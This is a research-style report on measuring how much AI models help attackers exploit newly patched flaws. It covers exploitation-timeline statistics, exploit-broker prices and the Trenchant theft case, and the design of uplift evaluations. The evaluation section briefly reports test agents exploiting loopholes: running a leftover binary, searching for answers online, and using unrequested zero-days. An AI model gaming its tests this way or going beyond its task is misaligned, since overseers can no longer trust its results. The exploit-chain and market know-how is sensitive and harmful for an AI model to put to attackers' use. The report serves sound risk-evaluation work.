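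| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Flaws included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of exploitation | All new entries on its list, however old the CVE | Median 120 days in 2025, 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| Rapid7 | Publication | Listing by CISA | Flaws that reached CISA's list | Median 8.5 days in 2024, 5.0 days in 2025 |
| Mandiant | Patch release | First exploitation | Exploited flaws, including zero-days | Mean −1 day in 2024, −7 days in 2025 |
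| Qualys | Public disclosure | First exploitation | Flaws in active use by attackers | Mean −1 day |

The starting dates cause some of the disagreement. A CVE can come out long after the flaw is public. *Zero Day Clock* (Jericho, 2026) gives the extreme example of a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that was disclosed in 1983 but has a CVE number from 1999. More recently, Garrity of VulnCheck told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026) that some flaws on the company's list appeared first in a public advisory, were then exploited, and got a CVE last. Measured from the CVE, such a flaw looks like a zero-day, although the attackers may have worked from the advisory. For an N-day, the patch release is a better starting date because the patch gives attackers new material to study.

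The end dates are also unreliable. CISA publishes the date it listed a flaw, not the date of the first known attack, so Rapid7's intervals usually end too late. The first attack is hard to date because victims often don't publish when it happened, or give only the month or quarter, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, an article on the company's 2023 data. The attacker must also have had the exploit before using it, perhaps by weeks.

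Jericho's essay criticises the Zero Day Clock, a website that shows the time to exploit falling from 2.3 years to 1.6 days over eight years. One of the site's pages defines this as the time until confirmed exploitation, and another as the time until an exploit is available. Jericho thinks the trend mostly reflects a change in record-keeping, because hardly anyone tracked exploitation systematically in 2018, when the chart begins. The site also counts 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB, the commercial database that Jericho works on, has 89. VulnDB is a rival product, so Jericho has a stake in the comparison, but the point about dates holds whichever database is better.

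Mandiant's negative mean comes from averaging zero-days with N-days. With invented figures:

If attackers exploit every zero-day 30 days before the patch and every N-day 30 days after it, and half of the flaws are zero-days, the mean time from patch to exploit is 0. If 60% are zero-days, the mean is 0.6 × (−30) + 0.4 × 30 = −6 days.

Nobody in this example got faster at working from a patch. Something similar happened in the real data when Mandiant's mean fell from 32 days to five in 2023. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* attributes the drop both to zero-days having considerably outpaced N-days and to attackers exploiting N-days sooner. The mean alone can't show how much each contributed.

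Mandiant's average also counts only the first attack on each flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that in 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server before there was a patch, and three more did so afterwards. The early groups didn't need a patch, an advisory or a model to read either. A model might have helped the later three, but the average leaves them out.

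The estimate also depends on whether it uses the mean or the median. In Rapid7's data for 2025, the mean time for a vulnerability to reach CISA's list was 28.5 days, nearly six times the median, because a few slow cases raise the mean.

Nearly all of these datasets come from companies that sell protection against attacks, and alarming numbers help their sales. Rapid7, for example, announced that "the predictive window has collapsed". VulnCheck sells information about exploited flaws, but it concluded that the volume and speed of exploitation were holding steady, which is some reason to trust it. For all of these companies, the published counts are safer to use than the headlines.

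### A baseline from 495 flaws

VulnCheck's headline figures seem to conflict on whether attackers got faster between 2025 and the first half of 2026. The share of flaws that attackers had exploited by the day the CVE came out fell from 28.93% to 23.43%, which suggests that they slowed down, but the median time to exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80.

Both can be true because entries at both ends of the list became less common, which moved the median earlier. Flaws more than a year old fell from 36% of new entries in 2025 to 30% in the first half of 2026, while those exploited between 1 and 31 days after publication rose from 9% to 15%.

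For an N-day, the useful figure is how often attackers start within a month of publication if they haven't started already. VulnCheck's counts for the first half of 2026 are enough to work it out:

- VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list.
- Attackers had exploited 114 of them by the day the CVE came out, and another 2 had no published CVE, which makes 116.
- That leaves 495 − 116 = 379 flaws.
- Attackers exploited 75 of these within 31 days, and 75 / 379 = 19.8%.

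Attackers exploited another 156 vulnerabilities within a year, bringing the total to 61%, and took longer than that to exploit the other 148. The same calculation for 2025 gives 80 / 628 = 12.7% within 31 days and 49% within a year. Early exploitation of N-days therefore seems to have become more common, even though the share exploited by publication day fell.

The 19.8% chance of an attack within a month doesn't apply to newly patched flaws in general, because all 495 flaws on the list were exploited and, as far as anyone knows, most flaws never are. VulnCheck puts the ratio of new KEVs to new CVEs at 1.4% for the half-year, which implies roughly 35,000 new CVEs. The 75 early cases are about 0.2% of that number, around a hundredth of the 19.8% figure. The 1.4% is not quite a probability either, since many of the 495 flaws have CVEs from earlier years.

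The baseline is the chance that an attacker *who tries* will succeed, and neither percentage measures exactly that. The 0.2% is far too low because it counts thousands of flaws that nobody wanted to exploit. The 19.8% is closer, but it still counts flaws that attackers ignored for two years and might have exploited quickly if they had tried, so it probably understates what a skilled and interested attacker could do. For a novice it is likely much too high, because it records the first success by anyone in the world.

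The mix of products also affects the estimate. Content management systems, the software that runs many websites, accounted for a third of the 495 flaws, and a large part of those were in WordPress plugins. In 2025, only 8 of the 884 flaws were in browsers. An evaluator assessing a Chrome flaw would do better to use a small set of browser flaws than all 495, even though the estimate will be rougher.

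Another problem is that reports of attacks often surface months later, so recent counts are probably too low. VulnCheck also grouped flaws by the date of their CVE, and found that attackers had exploited about 200 of those from the first half of 2026 within 31 days. The comparable figures were 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. The number of new CVEs had grown by 45% in six months, so early exploitation was not keeping pace. But the 2026 figure will probably rise, partly because a flaw published on 20 June had only ten days to be counted.

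The same effect makes recent attackers look faster than they are. If someone studies flaws published in June and stops at the end of the month, no delay in the data can be longer than 30 days. The fix is to follow every flaw for the same length of time, then wait several more months for reports to come in before counting.

### How fast organisations patch

The date an exploit becomes available matters only because of how many machines are still unpatched by then. Qualys studied more than a billion records of known exploited flaws from over 10,000 organisations across four years, according to IT Brief New Zealand. It found that 85% of vulnerable machines and other assets were still unpatched at disclosure, 33% after 21 days and 12% after 90 days. An exploit that arrives on day 21 can therefore be used against nearly three times as many targets as one that arrives on day 90. The exposure calculation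 includes this difference.

Organisations are also falling behind on urgent fixes. In 2025, 63% of critical flaws were still open after a week, up from 56% in 2022, even though organisations had increased the fixes they completed each year from 73 million to 473 million. These organisations presumably use Qualys's products, and those without a scanner may well be slower.

An older dataset shows firms fixing flaws much more slowly. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* draws on 3 billion findings from more than 500 firms and reports that a firm takes 159 days to fix half of its open vulnerabilities. That figure covers flaws of every kind, including many that no attacker has touched, while Qualys looked at flaws that firms have good reason to fix first. Empirical Security also warns against the usual measure, the mean time to fix a flaw. Firms often calculate it only from flaws they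 have closed, so it can improve when they fix the easy ones and leave the hard ones open. For a baseline, the evaluator needs the share of machines still vulnerable on each day.

On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them put off the rest. CISA noted that AI may further narrow the time between the release of a patch and exploitation of the flaw it fixes. The deadline for each flaw depends on four yes-or-no questions, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out in full: whether the flaw is on CISA's list, whether strangers can reach the machine over a public network, whether attackers can reliably automate the attack, and whether a successful attack gives total rather than partial control.

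| Reachable from a public network | Attack can be automated | Control gained | Deadline if on CISA's list | Deadline if not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 60 days |
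| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total or partial | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

A browser on an office computer probably counts as unreachable from outside. If attackers also can't automate the attack, an agency may leave the flaw until the next major upgrade, but it has only 14 days if CISA lists the flaw as exploited. The patch gap therefore depends partly on whether anyone has caught an attacker using the flaw. An attacker who uses an exploit quietly may keep the longer deadline in place, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that patching speed is unaffected by what attackers do.

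Agencies may fail to meet these requirements, but the requirements also affect organisations outside the agencies. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, is making its own matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026.

### Flaws that AI found

VulnCheck also checked whether attackers exploit flaws more often when AI helped to discover them. It combined a list from researchers at Berkeley with Garrity's record of CVEs that credit Anthropic. Of 1,061 such flaws, 14 (1.3%) were known to have been exploited in attacks. Only one of the 126 CVEs from Anthropic's programme was known to have been exploited, the Ghost flaw whose CVE number had been missing from Anthropic's ledger.

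The 1.3% is close to the general ratio of 1.4%, and VulnCheck concludes that the data do not suggest AI-discovered flaws are inherently more likely to be exploited. That is a fair reading, but with only 14 cases, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 2.2%, so the true rate could be well above or below the general one. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because the 1.3% is a share of one fixed group of flaws, many of them recent, while the 1.4% includes attacks on flaws that are years old. The count of 14 can only rise as later evidence of exploitation appears.

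The figure is very weak evidence about uplift because it concerns who found the flaw, and a model's help with an N-day comes after that. An attacker who uses a model to exploit a flaw that a person discovered would not appear among the 14. An attacker who found a flaw with AI and kept quiet would also be missing, since the lists include only discoveries that somebody has credited to AI. Many of the credited finders reported their flaws privately and held back the details, so the rate may be low partly because withholding worked.

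### Choosing an earlier reference period

Attack data from 2025 onwards already include attackers who use AI. Rapid7 reports that in 2025 attackers were using it to troubleshoot malware in almost real time. Comparing a new model with a 2026 baseline therefore measures only what that model adds to the AI help attackers already have. An estimate of AI's total uplift needs a baseline from before attackers had much help from AI.

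Bilge and Dumitras studied 2008 to 2011, a period unaffected by AI models but too long ago. Their data describe malicious files on Windows computers, and both software and the way it updates have changed a great deal since. The latest usable date is harder to set. Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and VulnCheck found that the timing of exploitation in 2025 was very similar to 2024. Models were also still poor at this work, as shown by the low CyberGym scores of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. AI therefore probably had little effect on data up to the end of 2024, and data from 2025 are usable with a warning. The rise from 12.7% to 19.8% came in the first half of 2026. AI may have contributed, but so may the growing number of WordPress flaws and changes in who reports attacks to VulnCheck.

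The year 2023 is a good choice because Mandiant published figures for N-days alone. It tracked 41 flaws from 2023 that attackers first exploited after the patch. CPO Magazine reports that attackers exploited 12% of them within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, which works out to 5, 12 and 23 flaws.

An evaluator can use these counts even when some time has passed. Suppose a week has gone by since the browser patch and nobody has reported an attack. In the 2023 data, 41 − 12 = 29 flaws still had no reported attack after a week, and attackers exploited 11 of them by the end of the month. The chance that attackers will exploit the browser flaw by the end of the month is therefore 11 / 29, or 38%, provided that they will exploit it eventually. With only 29 cases, the true figure could easily be 25% or 55%.

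Mandiant's 56% from 2023 and VulnCheck's 19.8% from 2026 don't show that attackers have slowed down. Mandiant included only flaws from a single year, so very long delays could not appear, while VulnCheck included flaws of any age. Limiting VulnCheck's figure to flaws that attackers exploited within a year raises it to 75 / 231, or 32%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in the kinds of flaw each company tracks. A comparison between periods has to use the same source, the same clock and the same kind of product in both, which often means recounting from one company's individual records.

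## Reading exploit prices as a measure of access

Some attackers don't need to work from a patch because they can buy a finished exploit from an exploit broker, a company that buys secret exploits and resells them, usually to governments. What these attackers could do without a model depends on what they can afford and who will sell to them. Prices are the most visible evidence of both, but most published prices are advertisements, and they cover several different goods.

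### How a sale works

Netragard (2010), an American security firm that bought exploits for resale to US clients, asked researchers to sign a nondisclosure agreement, prove their identity and fill in a form about the exploit. Its bids started at about $15,000.

The buyer also wants to know exactly what the exploit works on, and a small limitation can change the price a lot. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of leaked and published figures, includes a Linux exploit that the researcher Charlie Miller sold in 2007. A US agency offered $80,000 on condition that the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux. Miller eventually accepted $50,000 without that condition.

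An exploit that passes the test may stop working a week later if the vendor patches the flaw or changes nearby code. Buyers therefore often pay in stages. In June 2025 the Russian broker Operation Zero agreed to pay $500,000 for one exploit, $300,000 as a lump sum and the rest in two later payments of $100,000, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, a news report based on court papers. Such contracts generally made the later payments conditional on the code still working, so 40% of this price would have depended on the exploit working over about three months. In another deal the seller promised at least three months of support for $10,000 a month.

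A buyer may also want exclusive rights, because code is easy to copy and each extra user makes it more likely that a defender will notice an attack and the vendor will patch the flaw. In 2013, the Italian spyware company Hacking Team bought an Adobe Flash exploit for $45,000 without exclusive rights, so the author could sell the same code to others.

A patch destroys most of an exploit's resale value, but anyone who already has the code can still use it against machines that haven't updated. A government that bought an exploit for the browser flaw in May, for example, could still use it on day three.

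### What the buyer gets

Knowledge of a flaw is usually the cheapest thing for sale. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws to report them to vendors, normally pays between $500 and $150,000, according to ForkLog's *The zero-day market*. Turning a flaw into a reliable exploit takes more work. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offers $100,000 for an exploit that gives full control of a Windows machine to someone who can already run code on it.

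Some exploits work only if the attacker already has access to the machine. A full chain joins several exploits to take an attacker from outside the device to control of it. For a browser, the attacker typically needs one exploit to run code inside it, another to escape the sandbox (the restricted area where the browser handles web pages) and a third to take over the operating system. Crowdfense offers $1.5 million for a full chain against Chrome on desktop computers and $300,000 for one against Firefox. The eight Firefox exploits that Mythos Preview built ran in the stand-alone JavaScript engine, so each would be only the first exploit in such a chain.

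Other customers pay for access to a victim and never handle an exploit. The 2026 compilation reports that i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor whose files leaked in 2024, charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. It also gives a 2016 price list from the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group, which charged $500,000 for installation plus $650,000 for the first ten iPhones or Android phones, which works out to $115,000 a phone. For an attacker who wants one person's messages, these prices are a better comparison than the price of an iPhone exploit chain.

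### Offers, asking prices and sales

An offer is the price a broker advertises it will pay, usually a maximum. An asking price is what a seller hopes to get. A documented sale is supported by a contract, an invoice or a court record.

The Crowdfense figures are offers that TrendAI, the business arm of the security company Trend Micro, collected from the broker's public list in early 2026 for its report *Edge Under Siege*. TrendAI also recovered prices from an archived page of the Nvwa Project, a Chinese buying programme that no longer operates openly. SecurityWeek's *Russian Firm Offers $4 Million for Telegram Exploits* reports that Operation Zero sought exploits against the messaging service Telegram in a post on X in March 2025. ZeroFox's *The Underground Economist* describes a criminal forum listing from February 2026.

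| Item | Price | Grade | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone full chain that needs no action by the victim | $5–7 million | Offer | Crowdfense's list, from TrendAI |
| Chrome full chain, desktop | $1.5 million | Offer | Crowdfense's list, from TrendAI |
| Remote control of a Cisco or Fortinet network device | $100,000 | Offer | Crowdfense's list, from TrendAI |
| Telegram full chain | Up to $4 million | Offer, 2025 | Operation Zero's post, from SecurityWeek |
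| Remote control of a network device, China | $7,000–28,000 | Offer, historical | Nvwa's archived page, from TrendAI |
| Exploit for Cisco's office phone software | $70,000 | Asking price, 2026 | Forum post seen by ZeroFox |
| One tool stolen from a US contractor | $2 million | Documented contract, 2023 | Court papers, from Zero Day |
| Adobe Flash exploit, non-exclusive | $45,000 | Documented sale, 2013 | Leaked emails, from *Confirmed Historical Prices* |

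Offers can change greatly without any technical reason. Operation Zero advertised up to $20 million in 2023 for tools to hack iPhones and Android phones, and has since cut this to $2.5 million, according to Mexico Business News' *Operation Zero Offers up to US$4 Million for Telegram Exploits*. The larger figure may have been partly publicity, since phones surely did not become eight times easier to break into.

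The forum listing is even weaker evidence. The seller had just registered, gave few technical details and did not claim that the exploit was a zero-day. ZeroFox estimated a roughly even chance that it used a known flaw. The listing doesn't establish that anyone could buy a working Cisco zero-day for $70,000, or that anyone paid.

Typical sales are much smaller than the famous offers. *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (2017), notes on a study by the American research institute RAND, quotes the study's finding that most exploits on the government market sold for $50,000 to $100,000, and some for up to $300,000. A Flash exploit on the criminal market sold for $30,000 to $50,000. These figures are nearly ten years old, and because the study relied on interviews, they are estimated ranges rather than records of particular sales.

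One firm told RAND that its exploits cost three to five times the list prices of Zerodium, an American broker that has apparently since closed. The 2026 compilation, however, estimates that brokers pay only 30–70% of their advertised maximum. Both claims can be true if the first describes what customers pay and the second describes what exploit authors receive. An evaluator who wants to know whether an attacker could afford an exploit needs the customer's price, which brokers don't advertise.

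### The theft from Trenchant

The best-documented recent sale involved theft. Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, became a senior manager at Trenchant, which makes exploits for the US government and its allies and is owned by the defence contractor L3Harris. In April 2022 he contacted Operation Zero under the name John Taylor and agreed to sell it an exploit for about $240,000. By the middle of 2025 he had sold it eight items.

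Trenchant kept its sensitive code on a network not connected to the internet. Williams copied the code to a portable drive, moved it to a personal computer, removed anything that identified him or the company, and sent it to the broker. In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had one of its components. Williams became general manager that month, and the company had him supervise the person who ran the internal inquiry. He made his last sale in June 2025, days before meeting the FBI to discuss the theft.

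Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025, and a US court sentenced him to 87 months in prison on 24 February 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The same day, the US government sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and five associated people and firms. The five include a second broker, which operates in the UAE and Uzbekistan, and a suspected member of the Trickbot hacking group, according to SecurityWeek's *US Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*.

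Even this case doesn't give a single price. The contracts promised more than $4 million, and Williams received at least $1.3 million upfront. The Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) gives only the $1.3 million and describes the goods as eight zero-day exploits, while the Department of Justice calls them "cyber-exploit components". If some of the eight were only single links in an exploit chain, the average of about $160,000 each ($1.3 million divided by eight) is not the price of a complete exploit.

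The 2026 compilation nevertheless compares that average with Operation Zero's $20 million offer as proof that brokers pay far less than they advertise. But the $20 million was the maximum for a full phone chain, while the average is of upfront payments for eight unidentified items. Court papers show that the $2 million contract, signed in December 2023, was consistent with a bounty the broker had advertised that September, so for that item, at least, the offer was a fair guide to the agreed price.

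The case also shows how exploits leak from restricted stocks. Trenchant meant its tools only for the US government and selected allies. US officials say Operation Zero resold some of them to at least one unauthorised user. Williams also discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold. SecurityWeek had earlier described Operation Zero as selling only to Russian government and private organisations. The US Treasury now says that customers in non-NATO countries used exploits from Operation Zero in ransomware attacks, though this accusation concerns its sales in general, not the Trenchant tools specifically.

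Stolen or resold tools can spread much further. ForkLog reports that DarkSword, a kit for breaking into iPhones, was used for espionage, then for financial theft, and then appeared in March 2026 on the public code site GitHub, where anyone could get it for free. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a withheld exploit is out of a criminal's reach. The Williams case can't be used to calculate a leak rate, though, because outsiders don't know how many exploits Trenchant and similar companies hold or how many other thefts have gone unnoticed.

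### How long an exploit stays secret

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), the RAND study behind those price estimates, drew on rare access to a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. More than half were still publicly unknown. Exploits and their underlying flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after discovery, although a quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stock within a year.

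The two headline results don't quite match. The 6.9-year figure comes from a model of 127 exploits that assumes a constant risk of exposure. At that rate, 13.5% of exploits would be exposed in one year (1 − e^(−1/6.9)), more than twice the 5.7% that the study found by looking at one-year intervals. Treating the two figures as a range is safer than choosing one.

Brown, from the exploit company Exodus, thought both were too low. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown said that exploits last about one year on average, and between one month and three years. Brown gave no data, but a company that sells exploits has good reason to know when they stop working. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND's collection is small and may be unusual. The collection also records when flaws became public, so it would miss a foreign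 intelligence service that found the same flaw and kept it secret.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often two independent parties reported the same flaw to a vendor. The rate was 12.7% across more than 2,600 flaws. It was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. Ozment had earlier found a rate of just under 8% in Microsoft's bulletins from 2002 to 2004.

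In the first version of the Harvard paper, Herr and colleagues estimated a rediscovery rate of 15–20% from more than 4,300 flaws. Many of the reports marked as duplicates in Chrome's bug database came from Google's own automatic testing or from one person reporting twice. Herr and colleagues then checked the records by hand and kept only cases with two different finders, which lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates. They still counted Google's testing system as a finder when the other finder was an outsider.

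The two studies differ much more over short periods than in their headline rates. Over 60% of the repeat discoveries in Chrome came within a month of the first report, so someone else found at least 6.5% of the flaws within that month. In RAND's collection, the risk of exposure was below 1% over the first 90 days.

Part of the gap comes from what each study counts as a rediscovery. Herr and colleagues counted a second report to the vendor, while RAND counted a flaw only once it became public. The flaws probably differ too. Many people hunt for Chrome bugs with similar tools and for the same rewards, whereas a private team building exploits can choose obscure flaws and has no reason to keep those that everyone else is finding. Patching also stops reported flaws from being found again, so the Chrome rate would have been higher if Google had left them open. An evaluator should use the Chrome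 rate for an ordinary browser bug and RAND's for an exploit that a skilled team selected and kept.

Both studies predate large-scale searching by AI, so their rates are probably too low for 2026. The OpenSSL flaw that AISLE fixed before Anthropic reported it is an example of overlap, but one case doesn't give a rate. If AI made exposure five times as likely at any moment, RAND's average lifetime would fall from 6.9 years to about 1.4, and about half of a stock would become public within a year. Anthropic's ledger records when the company knew of each flaw, so researchers could eventually estimate the rate by counting how many of those flaws other people reported before the maintainers fixed them.

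### Why price is a poor measure of harm

Exploit prices reflect how hard an exploit is to make, how few people have it and how much governments will pay, not how much damage it does. The Code Red worm spread widely through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched, and no broker would have paid much for an exploit for that flaw. The $35 million loss that Williams admitted causing was Trenchant's own, so it doesn't measure harm to victims either.

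TrendAI argues that exploits for firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network are cheap for the access they give. A $100,000 exploit that compromises 100 organisations costs $1,000 per victim, whereas a phone exploit costs millions and, in TrendAI's tables, gives access to a "single device". The per-victim calculation is useful, but the comparison with phones is unfair because a spy agency can reuse a phone exploit until someone detects it. TrendAI also says that brokers pay only two to five times its own competition prizes for small network devices, but its figures of $50,000 from the broker and $3,000 to $25,000 in prizes give a range of 2 to 17 times.

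The API bill for an exploit that a model built from a patch isn't directly comparable to a broker's price for a zero-day, because the broker's customer gets more. Unlike an N-day exploit, a zero-day works on fully updated machines. The customer is also paying for secrecy, reliability, support and perhaps exclusive use. A $1.5 million Chrome chain costs about $4,100 a day if it lasts a year and about $600 a day if it lasts 6.9 years. An exploit built from a public patch may be useful for ten days, with fewer targets on each day than a zero-day would have, and a rival can build the same exploit from the same patch.

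Labour is a better comparison. Ablon and Bogart found that the team took a median of 22 days to develop a fully working exploit once it had an exploitable flaw. At that pace, a professional would finish too late to exploit a Windows machine that restarts and updates on day 11. However, the team was working on secret flaws and had no patch deadline, so the same people could probably have worked faster on an N-day.

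### Baselines by budget and access

Attackers may already have an exploit, buy one, or build one themselves. Let *b* be the chance that an attacker already has the exploit or can buy it before the deadline. Let *q₀* be the chance of building it in time without the model, and *q₁* the chance with the model. If buying and building succeed independently, the attacker fails only when both fail:

> baseline = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − q₀)
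>
> success with the model = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − q₁)
>
> uplift = (1 − b)(q₁ − q₀)

With invented figures, for a model that raises every attacker's chance of building the exploit by 30 points:

| Attacker | Has or can buy it (b) | Builds it alone (q₀) | Builds it with the model (q₁) | Baseline | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence service | 60% | 50% | 80% | 80% | 12 points |
| Criminal group with $100,000 | 10% | 15% | 45% | 23.5% | 27 points |
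| Novice with no money | 0% | 1% | 31% | 1% | 30 points |

The model is equally capable in all three cases, but the intelligence service gains least because it would often have had the exploit anyway. The novice's 30-point gain depends on the model doing nearly all the work. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, nearly everyone failed the harder attacks even with AI. A model that still needs an expert to guide it would probably help the criminal group most.

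This calculation omits some benefits to an intelligence service. If a model lets it exploit patched flaws cheaply, the service can save its zero-days for targets that update promptly. China-aligned groups used generative AI to improve exploits in the first half of 2026, according to TrendAI (2026). TrendAI also studied the leaked workstation of an operator it considers probably China-aligned. The operator already had exploit tools for Ivanti network devices, and in 2025 used AI services heavily to translate code between programming languages. AI may help such groups more by saving labour than by widening their access.

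Money alone doesn't determine *b*. Crowdfense says it sells only under strict export controls, so a criminal group with $2 million couldn't buy from it directly, although a less careful broker may resell to the group. In China, finders must report flaws to state authorities within 24 or 48 hours. TrendAI thinks this gives state-aligned groups a steady supply at little cost. If so, their access is much better than their spending would suggest.

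The value of *b* also depends on what counts as success. If success means exploiting this browser flaw, *b* includes only exploits for that flaw. If it means getting into the target's computer by any route, *b* includes every other suitable zero-day the intelligence service holds, and the uplift may be close to zero. For the novice, who holds none, the two definitions give almost the same answer.

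## Designing the test conditions

The chances of building an exploit in the last table are invented numbers. To get real ones, an evaluator has to run a test that puts a particular kind of attacker in the information state of a particular day. The choices come in this order, since most of them depend on the ones before:

1. Fix a date.
2. List the materials that were public on that date.
3. Remove anything that was private or came out later.
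4. Choose the attacker.
5. Choose the tools for the comparison group.
6. Define success.
7. Set limits on time and money.

### The date and the materials

The test for the browser flaw is set on the third day after the patch. A test of the same flaw set a few months later could give the opposite answer, because Google may have made the bug report public by then, along with the triggering input.

The list for day three includes the advisory, the CVE record, the code before and after the fix, the commit message, any test included with the fix, and anything outsiders have posted by then. The evaluator should save copies rather than links, because advisories and CVE records can gain detail later.

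The remaining exploit details are hard to remove. A copy of a project's source code usually includes its history, and a copy made today may include a later, more thorough repair of the same flaw. Even seemingly harmless leftover files can change a test. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, the agents were supposed to test inputs only by sending them to a server. However, the archive for one of the ten tasks still contained a compiled copy of the program. In 27 of the 36 runs at that task, the agent ran the copy, which let it try inputs privately before sending them to the server.

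The live internet is the biggest source of leaked details. According to the *Leaderboard integrity update* from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work at a command line, the most common loophole is agents looking up solutions online. If the test is set at a past date, a search today also returns analyses written after that date. Many evaluators therefore cut the agent off from the web. That is safe, but a real attacker could have searched the web at the time. A saved collection of pages from before the date, which both groups can search, would be better, though it takes a lot of work to build. If the evaluator has to leave the internet on, someone should check the transcripts. NIST, the US standards agency, had other models read them and flag any internet search, then reviewed the flagged runs by hand.

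### The attacker and the comparison tools

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main ways to evaluate misuse: automated tests, red-teaming by experts, and trials that compare people with and without a model. The method partly determines which kind of attacker the test represents. An automated test of an agent represents someone who can pay for the agent and start it. Red-teaming by experts represents expert attackers, and their success is weak evidence that a novice would succeed.

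The comparison group should have everything this attacker could have used on that date. That normally means a search engine, a debugger, public collections of exploits as they stood that day, scanners that check systems for known flaws, older AI models, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

A scanner running without a human operator is a poor comparison for an AI model. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 against 15 known flaws, mostly in websites and web software. Two open-source scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, exploited none of them. But Fang and colleagues point out that neither scanner can exploit a flaw without a person directing it, and they could not run the scanners on several of the flaws at all. The result therefore shows only what the scanners did on their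 own, and a security tester using Metasploit might have exploited many of the 15.

The hardest choice is which AI models to include. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing each new open-weight model with existing tools and closed models, and reports that most evaluations still don't do this systematically. The two possible baselines give different kinds of uplift:

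> uplift over no AI = p(new model) − p(no AI)
>
> uplift over the best available model = p(new model) − p(best available model)

Suppose 10% of attackers succeed without AI, 24% succeed with the best model already available to them, and 30% succeed with the new model. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points over no AI and 6 points over the existing model. A developer deciding what the new model should refuse needs the 6-point figure, because attackers can already get the other 14 points from the existing model.

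The 14 points are no longer a small correction. In 2024 Fang and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, and none exploited any of the flaws. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, from November 2026, ran twelve configurations of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on a single graphics card, with three attempts at each of ten CyberGym tasks. The best configurations each succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts. A compressed version whose parameters take up only 14 gigabytes succeeded in 19 attempts, and the smallest model succeeded in 14 attempts. These successes are only proofs of concept, and the study used only ten tasks. Still, a comparison group without such a model now lacks a tool that anyone with a good graphics card can run in private.

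The highest-scoring model isn't always the best one available to an attacker. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that in June 2026 GPT-5.5-Cyber led on CyberGym with 85.6%, ahead of Mythos 5, but that OpenAI had released it only to verified defenders. A test that simulates an ordinary criminal therefore shouldn't include it. Refusals also affect rankings. In a cybersecurity ranking by the independent tester Vals AI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 41.07%, while Qwen 3.8 27B, a small open-weight model, scored 67.80%. Astra is surely the more capable of the two, but an attacker would get further with Qwen because it answers. Astra probably scored low because of refusals, since OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model will refuse advanced tasks such as writing proofs of concept.

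The comparison models should run as an attacker would find them, including their refusals. The model under test should run without its safeguards, because the evaluator is trying to learn what it should refuse.

### Success and limits

Success has to be an outcome that the evaluator can check and the attacker would want. A crash is easy to check, but a test about exploits that counts a crash as success will overstate what the attacker gets.

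Some benchmarks instead test for more than an attacker needs. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent 920 past vulnerabilities and requires it to find each flaw, trigger it and then write a patch. That is a sensible test for a defender, but an agent that triggers the flaw and writes a bad patch fails the task, even though an attacker doesn't need a patch.

The definition of success also has to specify whether the model may exploit any flaw or only the one in the advisory. While OpenAI was testing whether GPT-6 Astra could exploit certain flaws in Chrome, the model found two zero-days and used those. These runs count as successes if the goal is control of the browser. They don't count if the goal is to exploit the flaw in the advisory, and they can't be used to measure whether the withheld details matter. NIST's reviewer models could also flag successful solutions that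 differed from the expected one, which is an easy way to find such cases.

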